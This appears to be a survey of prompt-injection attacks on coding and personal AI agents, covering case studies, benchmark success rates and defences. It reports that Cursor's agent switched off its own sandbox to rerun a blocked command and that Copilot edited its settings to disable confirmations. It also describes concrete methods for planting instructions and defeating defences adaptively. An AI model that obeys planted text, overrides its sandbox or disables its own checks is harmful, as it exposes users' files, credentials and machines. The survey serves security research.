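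The attack probably began with the planted text, but this is not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to an issue whose title contained an injection. Khan considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it. He found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, so the attacker probably didn't learn about the flaw from his post.

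### Allowed commands that do something else

GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) shows that `git diff` could start an attacker's program in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop application for developers who work with coding agents. The command seems even safer than installing a package, which many developers would allow without a second look, because it is meant only to display the changes in a file.

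Git, the program that tracks changes to code, lets a project's configuration name a program that processes certain files before Git compares them. An attacker can name their own program there, and Git runs it when the developer views the changes, so the attack doesn't have to deceive a model. DeepSeek-Reasonix's developers had blocked four similar settings but left this one open, although a comment in their code mentioned it. They have since released a fix. Copying a project from a server in the usual way doesn't copy this configuration, so the attacker would have to deliver the project differently, for example as an archive. GitLab found the same kind of flaw in several widely used coding agents.

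An attacker can also spread the harm over several commands. *MOSAIC* (2026) builds attacks from commands that are harmless on their own but affect one another through the state of the computer. One command might change where the computer looks for programs, so that a later, ordinary command starts the wrong program. A check that considers each command separately could approve both.

A malicious project may also look harmless to a person who inspects it. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which such a project led Claude Code to open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands.

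### Commands that users approve without understanding

In a demonstration against Cursor, a web page in the code editor's built-in browser showed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent proposed running the command in the shell, which the developer could approve by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent switched off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

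In the test, the command only opened a calculator. An attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). The attack depended on the model and didn't always work. Forever Security, which found the flaw, reported it on 10 September 2026, and Cursor fixed it on 1 October.

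Forever Security also found that a web page stored in a malicious project could read other files on the developer's computer through Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because the developer must first agree to trust the project's folder. But Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Gal Weizman of Forever Security argues that the trust prompt offers no real protection because the assistants are unusable unless the developer agrees, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

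Some users approve an agent's actions in advance. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker planted instructions in an issue on a user's public project. When the user asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted one through GitHub's official MCP server. It then used the server's tools to read the user's private projects and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anyone could read. The leak included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

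Claude Desktop normally asks the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The agent also had access to both the public and the private projects, so no call exceeded its permissions. Invariant Labs used demonstration projects, and the published account includes no real victims. GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing its server, because every tool worked as intended. Invariant Labs recommends restricting the agent to one project per session, which would stop this leak but also prevent legitimate work across several projects. Researchers have since found the same pattern in Microsoft's Azure DevOps, where a hidden instruction can exploit the developer's permissions (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*).

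### Edits that change the agent's permissions

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack on Copilot in VS Code that began with instructions in a source file, though a web page or an issue would also have worked. Copilot used its file-editing tool to add a line to the project's settings that turned off all confirmations. It could do this because it didn't need permission to write files in the project, and its changes were saved immediately, without review. The next command then ran without approval.

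The demonstrations opened a calculator and connected the computer to a server that could control it remotely. The researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation at the time, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record of the flaw. Ari Marzuk, another researcher who had found the flaw, announced in November that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released a second one. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his message.

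Blocking edits to one settings file isn't enough to stop these attacks. The same researcher found other files that Copilot could edit to run commands, including one that defines a project's routine tasks. Developers often use several agents on the same project, so one agent could also change the settings of another.

Many coding agents read standing instructions from a file in the folder where they start, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, so a malicious file there can influence an agent without the agent having to edit it first. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. Nobody knew how it got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything.

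When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then used its shell to install a package named in the file. It installed the package, usually a harmless substitute, in more than 90% of attempts. Codex follows such a file only in folders it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The file contained 13 KB of mundane engineering guidelines, which helped because Codex refused a short request to install a package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

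The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. The file contained instructions to make a small settings change that would send the agent's requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The researchers used a captured token to take over an account, and in about a fifth of the tests they could also run commands in the same session.

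Forever Security's software stopped the original file before it did any harm. The company says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because the agents are supposed to obey these files. That may be too generous, since the vendors could at least have their agents put less trust in a folder that any website can write to. For now, the advice to users is not to start coding agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file they didn't write.

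### A personal agent with a shell

OpenClaw connects a language model to services such as email, WhatsApp and Google Drive, and can run commands on its owner's computer. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist set it up on a spare computer with fake documents and had it summarise unread email every five minutes. He then emailed it from an address it had no record of.

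The first email asked for bank details. The agent used its shell to search the documents folder, found a fake bank statement and sent it back as an attachment, though the journalist hadn't told it which file to choose or how to reply. Later emails got it to delete the folder and to download and run a script. The agent had standing access to the shell and the email account, so nobody had to approve any of this.

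The agent in these tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sent the bank details and ran commands just as readily, but GPT-5-Nano asked for confirmation, and two Gemini models wouldn't delete files or run scripts without confirmation. The journalist doesn't describe any repeated trials, so the differences between models are only suggestive. There was no single bug for OpenClaw's developers to fix, and its setup process already warned that the software was experimental and potentially dangerous.

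### Which attacks had real victims?

| Case | How it got past the controls | Real compromise? | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | Allowed command | Yes | About 4,000 downloads |
| Cursor's browser, 2026 | Approval with one key | No, a demonstration | Researchers' computer |
| GitHub's MCP server, 2025 | Approval in advance | No, a demonstration | Demonstration account |
| Copilot's settings, 2025 | Edited settings | No, a demonstration | Researchers' computers |
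| Codex in Downloads, 2026 | Trusted file and edited settings | A real attempt, stopped | One customer's computer |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Standing access | No, a journalist's test | His own computer |

Nakibly and Babo looked for further attempts in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. They searched for text that GitHub hides from people but agents receive, and checked the results with language models and by hand. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half were aimed at agents that projects use to sort issues, review code or build software.

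One attack was in an issue filed in July 2026 with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The issue looked to a person like an ordinary crash report, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the agent that finds the project's duplicate issues. The agent was to use its shell to copy an access token into a variable that later steps might reveal. The attacker knew the name of the agent's shell tool. One in five of the 43 attacks showed this kind of knowledge, which suggests that the attackers had read the project's automation files.

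When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The replay doesn't show whether the real agents obeyed. The census also undercounts planted instructions because it covers only hidden text, which excludes visible injections like the one in the issue title in the Cline case.

Two thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found wasn't hostile. Projects used it to pass notes between their own agents, and some of these notes recorded approvals or skipped checks. They found 47 such notes in 10 projects. Anyone who can comment on such a project can write a note in the same format, so an attacker might be able to forge an approval.

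Attackers can also reach coding agents' users through add-ons, without planting any text for a model. On 29 October 2026, someone with stolen credentials replaced the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a version that tried to install a backdoor. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. In tests, a flaw in four coding agents let a plugin's owner replace a version that users had pinned (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*), and a flaw in OpenCode let a malicious MCP server run commands on Windows (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, 2026).

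### How often coding agents obeyed in tests

The individual cases show that these attacks are possible, but most don't show how often they work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Your AI, My Shell*. They planted instructions in coding rules, which are files of guidelines that developers download for their agents. They wrote 314 payloads based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each payload described an action, such as listing the computer's settings or creating a user account, and presented it as a compulsory first step for debugging. The researchers then asked the agent to tidy up a project according to the rules.

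The table shows how often each editor ran the attacker's command in a TypeScript project:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, model chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the attacker's commands almost twice as often in Cursor as in Copilot, so the software around the model strongly affects whether an attack works. Across five projects, Cursor's automatic mode ran between 66.9% and 84.1% of the commands. It carried out 91.1% of the attacks that gathered information about the computer, 68.2% of those that sought credentials and 55.6% of those that sent data out.

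These rates come from tests that favoured the attacker. The researchers had switched on automatic approval, so no person could stop a command. The payloads were also in a file that the agent was supposed to follow, unlike an issue posted by a stranger. A program counted an attack as successful even if the executed command only partly matched the expected one. But a manual check of 339 results found that the program was right 99.1% of the time and that 89.6% of successful attacks did everything the attacker intended.

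In a smaller test with 20 payloads, Liu and colleagues varied the wording of the user's request, and Cursor ran the command for at least 15 payloads under every wording. Changing the payload had a much larger effect. Of two versions with less explanation of why the command was necessary, one succeeded once and the other never succeeded.

Newer agents have resisted such attacks better, though the tests aren't directly comparable. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) hid instructions in a project's configuration file and asked agents to set up the project. Codex followed the hidden instructions in 31.0% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 25.0% with GPT-5.5. OpenCode followed them in 17.1% with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code in 5.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task with the instruction in a test file, the rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 rose to 51.3%.

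The user's wording made more difference here than in Liu and colleagues' test. Codex with GPT-5.4 followed the attacker's instructions in 37.5% of runs when the user's request to prepare the project was vague and full of typos, and in 17.5% when it was terse. Each figure comes from only about 40 runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary planted instructions worked in 23.3% of cases on Codex and 16.7% on Claude Code. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex, so it may have avoided some attacks by doing less.

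Repeated attempts help the attacker. *IterInject* (2026) revised its payloads after each failure and fully achieved five of nine goals against Claude Code, while a plain instruction achieved one. It got the agent to read a sensitive file and make a network request, but not to run the intended shell command. All three attempts to create or change files succeeded only partly. The difference may mean that Claude Code's permission checks guard local commands better than outgoing requests.

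## How often do these attacks succeed against current models?

In a test of malicious MCP tools, one kind of attack on GPT-5 succeeded 98.75% of the time and another succeeded 0.33% of the time. Newer models have been tested mainly by the companies that make them, and most of the success rates in those tests are much lower. All of these rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could do and what the test counted as a success.

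### What a success rate depends on

An attack's measured success rate can depend on what the attacker knows and how much effort they make. If a planted email hijacks a mail assistant 5% of the time in a test, the attacker may have sent one standard message, or may have known the assistant's model and tools and spent a week rewriting the message. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the wording of the payload alone made a large difference to the success rate.

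The 5% could also be the chance that a single email works, or the chance that at least one of a hundred emails works. In the second case, the attack is much weaker. "Works" could mean that the model wrote a call to `send_email`, or that the invoice reached the attacker's address.

A test should also report whether the agent still does its job, because an assistant that never calls `read_mail` would be immune to planted emails but couldn't help its owner with email.

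Early benchmarks fixed only some of these conditions. InjecAgent, from 2024, uses prewritten payloads, and GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of the test cases. It doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the user's task. AgentDojo, whose simulated services several of the studies above used, checks at the end of each run whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. AgentDojo found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, a pattern that later researchers have debated.

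### MCP Security Bench

Both of those benchmarks predate the wide use of MCP. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents with real tools running on MCP servers. They collected 304 popular legitimate tools and wrote 65 user tasks for them, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They then altered legitimate tools to make 405 malicious ones. Combining these with six attacker goals, such as shutting down a running program or changing stored data, gave 2,000 attack instances.

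The attacker controls an MCP server and can plant text in outside data, but can't change the model or the user's request. The malicious text follows fixed templates, so the attacker doesn't adapt it to each model. Afterwards, a program checks the computer to see whether the attacker achieved their goal.

The benchmark has twelve attack types. Five use a single trick:

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
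|---|---|---|
| Extra field in a tool's arguments | 76.5% | 98.75% |
| Tool result that claims to come from the user | 45.7% | 0.33% |
| Tool result with a false error and instructions for fixing it | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| Instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Instruction in outside data, returned by an honest tool | 20.0% | 30.0% |

The other seven attacks are combinations. Most of them first get the agent to call a malicious tool by giving it a name similar to a legitimate tool's, praising it in its description, or having another tool redirect the agent to it.

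Across all twelve types, the attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst at 60.9%, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 58.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 52.5%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 19.7%. (The study's introduction mentions a peak of 75.83%, which doesn't appear in its main results. It also refers to nine models instead of ten, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft.)

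The highest rates in the table are less alarming than they look. In the study's example of an extra field, the field collects the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive. The agent also had no legitimate tool to use instead. When the malicious tool was promoted with praise to compete with a legitimate one, the average rate for the same trick fell from 76.5% to 42.5%.

The attack in the last row is the most similar to the stranger's email, because the tool is legitimate and only the data is malicious. Five of the ten models never followed the malicious instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 followed them 75% of the time. But every rate for this attack is a multiple of 5%, so Zhang and colleagues probably tested it with only 20 cases per model.

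GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a malicious tool's result, even when the result was presented as a message from the user, but it followed about half of the instructions in tool descriptions. Those descriptions appear alongside the developer's rules, so training a model to distrust tool results may do little to protect it from instructions in the descriptions.

To account for usefulness, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of user tasks the agent completed during the attacks by the share of attacks that failed:

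```
score = tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5:         0.843 × (1 − 0.372) = 0.53
Llama 3.1 8B:  0.341 × (1 − 0.197) = 0.27
```

GPT-5 has the best score of the ten models. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the most attacks but finished only a third of the tasks, so its score is about half of GPT-5's. A task counts as complete if the agent called the legitimate tools it required, so the score doesn't measure whether the user got a correct answer.

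### A public competition and the models of 2026

All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. The most useful comparison of newer models came from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of them. Their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

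Gray Swan then worked with the two institutes and several developers on a benchmark with 28 new scenarios. Participants looked for planted instructions that would make an agent steal data, destroy it, compromise a computer or move money. From their successful attacks, the organisers kept 1,130 that worked on many different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

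| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol.

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. That difference, if anything, helped the rivals, but Anthropic helped build the benchmark and chose to publish the comparison. It also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that the result isn't comparable, because that model was a target in the competition and the attacks were selected partly because they worked on it.

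The attacks are also a fixed set, found before Opus 5 came out. Anthropic cautions that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on and the larger set of attacks seems harder. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller set. Attacks succeeded about a third as often against Astra as against Sol on the larger set, and about a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol on the smaller one.

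OpenAI also has an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted its indirect injections 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so this result may partly reflect how well Astra has learned to resist this particular attacker.

Sol, which resisted 97% of single attempts on one benchmark, did much worse on another of OpenAI's tests. An agent doing a browsing task came across a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not a good guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

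### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also ran three tests in which the attacker improved with practice. The attacker got 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

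| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |

In the coding column, about half a percent of attack attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a developer who runs an agent on one project, while the share of scenarios is a better measure of whether a patient attacker can eventually succeed.

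The coding test is easier on the models than the other two columns suggest, because Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, practised on older models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 might do better. If Opus 4.8 was among the older models, the table also exaggerates the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, by contrast, the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

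Reasoning didn't consistently make attacks less successful. Without it, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

Anthropic's products add safeguards for their users. With the strongest ones switched on, none of the 1,290 browser attempts against Opus 5, which covered 129 scenarios, succeeded. This is a good result, but attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of scenarios, even if the 129 tested are typical of what attackers will try.

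Results from different system cards are risky to compare, even when the tests sound alike. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. The later Opus 4.8 failed in 7 to 17% of attempts, but a stronger attacker or different scenarios are more likely to explain the gap than a far worse model.

Anthropic previously also offered people rewards for attacking its latest model. It was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card, so the figures above don't include people attacking Opus 5 directly.

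### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

p = 1%, n = 100:   1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%
```

Under this formula, even with a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

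Published results let us check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The predictions below apply the formula to each model's rate for a single attempt:

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
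| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes every time, and the gap is widest for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts. (That the measured rate there is also 63% is a coincidence.)

The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one assistant in a hundred obeys every planted email and the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is 1%, but sending a hundred emails to the same assistant still works only 1% of the time, because an assistant that ignores the first email will almost certainly ignore the rest.

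Opus 5's computer-use results come close to this extreme. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. If those successes had been spread at random across the 14 scenarios, we would expect about nine scenarios to have at least one. Instead, all 15 were in the same scenario, where attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The average is therefore too low for that scenario and too high for the other 13.

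Repeating the same message may also add little, since a model that has rejected it once will often reject it again, and a vendor that notices repeated attempts can block the sender. But an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, as several of the automated attacks described earlier do.

Anthropic argues that the attackers in its tests have advantages that real ones usually lack, because a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The argument is fair for an attack on one company's agent, but less reassuring for a payload on a public web page, which, as Anthropic also points out, can reach every agent that reads the page.

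That attacker's expected number of victims is the number of agents multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% follow its instructions on average, we should expect 20 victims. But a particular payload might succeed against none of them or several hundred, because agents that run the same model tend to fail together.

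### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

Zhang and colleagues found that models that completed more user tasks were also hijacked more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 across ten models. They explain that the attacker's goal also requires tool calls, so a model that is good at using tools and following instructions is also good at carrying out the attacker's goal.

But they measured capability by how many tasks an agent completed while under attack. An agent that rarely makes a correct tool call will complete few tasks and carry out few attacks, so the two numbers would rise together even if capability didn't make a model easier to trick. For a similar reason, Claude Haiku 4.5 may have looked safer in Rashidi's tests than it was.

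GPT-5 is the clearest exception in the data. It completed 84% of the tasks, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks on it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 61% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Among the newer models, the pattern often reverses, and the more capable models are harder to hijack. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and the hardest to hijack. Attacks succeed against it less than half as often as against Luna. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and was more resistant in every test that Anthropic published.

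In the browser test, however, attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in 5.9% of attempts without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. They succeeded against the later Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts, apparently in the same test, since Opus 4.8 has the same score in both reports. Sonnet 5, from a less expensive line of models than Opus 5, did better than Opus 5 in the browser and in coding but worse in computer use and on Gray Swan's benchmark.

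A model's capability alone doesn't reliably predict how well it resists these attacks. A very weak model may be safe because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions. Among models that can carry them out, resistance seems to depend more on how the developer trained the model, and on whether that training covered the kind of content the agent is reading.

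## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

To stop the stranger's email from hijacking the mail assistant, developers can train the model to ignore the email's request, filter the email before the model reads it, check the call before it runs, keep the email away from the model that makes decisions, or limit what any call can do.

Most of these defences do well against the payloads their developers tested, but many fail against an attacker who knows how they work and keeps trying.

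### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Every attack repeatedly proposed payloads, scored them and used the best ones to write the next. Against agents, the researchers mainly used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the payloads. The defended agent processed each payload, and another model scored the result from 1 to 10 and described what the agent had done. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

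The table shows results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard payload. The adaptive column gives the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working payload, and the last column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
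| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text from instructions | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Looks for injections with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI's detector | Looks for injections with a classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
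| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Looks for injections with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |

A test with the fixed payload can be useless on a stronger model. GPT-5 Mini never followed that payload, even without a defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly. But the search hijacked the model in 75% of scenarios without a defence, and in 47 to 81% with the defences in the table.

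The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so much of the humans' advantage came from having many people try.

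These results show that an attacker can break a defence, but they don't measure how often a single email would get through. In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, but made no such reduction on GPT-5. An attacker who sends one email without practising would therefore succeed much less often than the table suggests. But an attacker who can set up a copy of the same assistant can test payloads on it and send only the best one.

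### Training the model to rank its sources

Training takes effect when the model reads the email. Developers give the model examples of outside text that contains instructions and reward it for following only the user's instructions. A well-trained assistant would mention the stranger's request in its summary but would not write the call to `send_email`.

StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two research versions of this idea. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried, often with text that imitated a system message, though they only had to make the model write a fixed phrase. Meta SecAlign, designed with agents in mind, had a reported attack success rate of 2% in AgentDojo, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%.

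The same thing happened earlier with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, and training helped only when the attacks were optimised against the model as it learned. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is closer to the second method. Claude Opus 5 resists attacks far better than these research models, though practised attacks still sometimes succeed.

Defences that train the model add no delay when it is used, but they can change how well it works. In tests by He and colleagues, StruQ cut the share of tasks that Llama 3 8B completed from 35% to 18%. Meta SecAlign raised the share for Llama 3.3 70B from 60% to 78%, largely because the training corrected the original model's frequent malformed tool calls.

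### Filtering and parsing tool results

A filter checks what `read_mail` returns before the model takes its next step. A classifier would probably catch an email that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, but it has more trouble with a message that sounds like office routine. One payload that got past Protect AI's detector described deleting a file as the company's normal way of logging a rescheduled meeting. A stricter classifier would catch more such messages but also block more legitimate ones, and two of the classifiers in the table already cut the number of tasks the agent completes by nearly half.

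Yu and colleagues' ParseData module filters tool results without trying to recognise attacks. Before a tool runs, the module prompts the model to specify what data it expects, in what format, and which values would make sense. Afterwards, a model extracts only that data from the result. If the mail assistant looks up Ben's address in a contact list, it receives only the address, not any instruction hidden in the comments field.

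A summary of unread mail needs the full text of each message, so there is little for ParseData to remove. A second module, CheckTool, handles such cases:

1. It shows the tool result to a model and watches whether the model writes a tool call.
2. If the model writes no call, the text goes on to the agent.
3. If the model writes a call, it must then remove the passages that triggered it.

The stranger's email would trigger `send_email` in the first step, and the third step would remove its request. The table shows the effect of using ParseData and then CheckTool. The attack uses the strongest of the three fixed payloads that Yu and colleagues tried.

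| Model | Tasks completed, without → with defence | Attack success, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 22.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

The reported average attack success rates of 0 to 0.34% include runs without an attack, which count as zero. Over the three attacks alone, the averages are 0 to 0.45%.

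CheckTool caused most of the drop in completed tasks on Qwen3-32B, because the model mistook ordinary content for a trigger and deleted it. With ParseData alone and the whole conversation available to the parser, Qwen3-32B completed 72.2% of tasks, and the attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time. With the same setup, Llama completed only 25.8% of tasks.

Yu and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, but the results for MELON suggest that CheckTool would be vulnerable to them. MELON reruns the agent with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to those results. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how MELON worked. With that information, the attacking model added a condition that made the instruction inactive during a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.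 Like MELON, CheckTool examines the text outside the user's real task, so a similar condition might get past it.

### Asking what caused the call

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, waits until the model has written a call and then tests whether the user's request or the tool results produced it. Let c be the call, H the real context, and H⁰ the same context with tool results that still contain the facts but no longer push the model towards an action. The influence of the results on the call is:

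```
influence(c) = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H⁰)
```

Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of calling `send_email` after reading the stranger's message and a 1% chance after reading a neutral version. The influence is 4.1. If the chance of calling `read_calendar` is 50% with the stranger's message and 45% with the neutral version, the influence is only 0.1, and the call probably serves the user.

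Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard replaces the calculation with a second run:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like text into prose and commands into reports, so "forward the invoice" becomes "the text states that the invoice should be forwarded".
3. The agent's model receives the user's request, its own earlier calls and the rewritten results, and proposes its next call again.
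4. The runtime executes the original call if the second run produced the same one. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's request.

If the call fails this test, the agent gets an empty result and a warning. The third step reuses the earlier calls because two independent runs would diverge even without an attack. The original run continues with the unaltered results, since rewriting can lose details. GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.8% of tasks when it worked only from rewritten results, compared with 70.6% under AttriGuard.

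No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in AgentDojo. From the original 944 cases, the researchers had removed 62 in which the attack involved no tool call or the user had let outside text decide what to do. With weaker rewriting, where the model only turned code-like text into prose, one type of attack succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini.

Next, He and colleagues adapted Nasr and colleagues' search, giving it a description of AttriGuard and information about each blocked call. With 200 attempts per case, the search succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. On the same cases with Gemini, the search defeated PIGuard in 52% of them and MELON in 82%.

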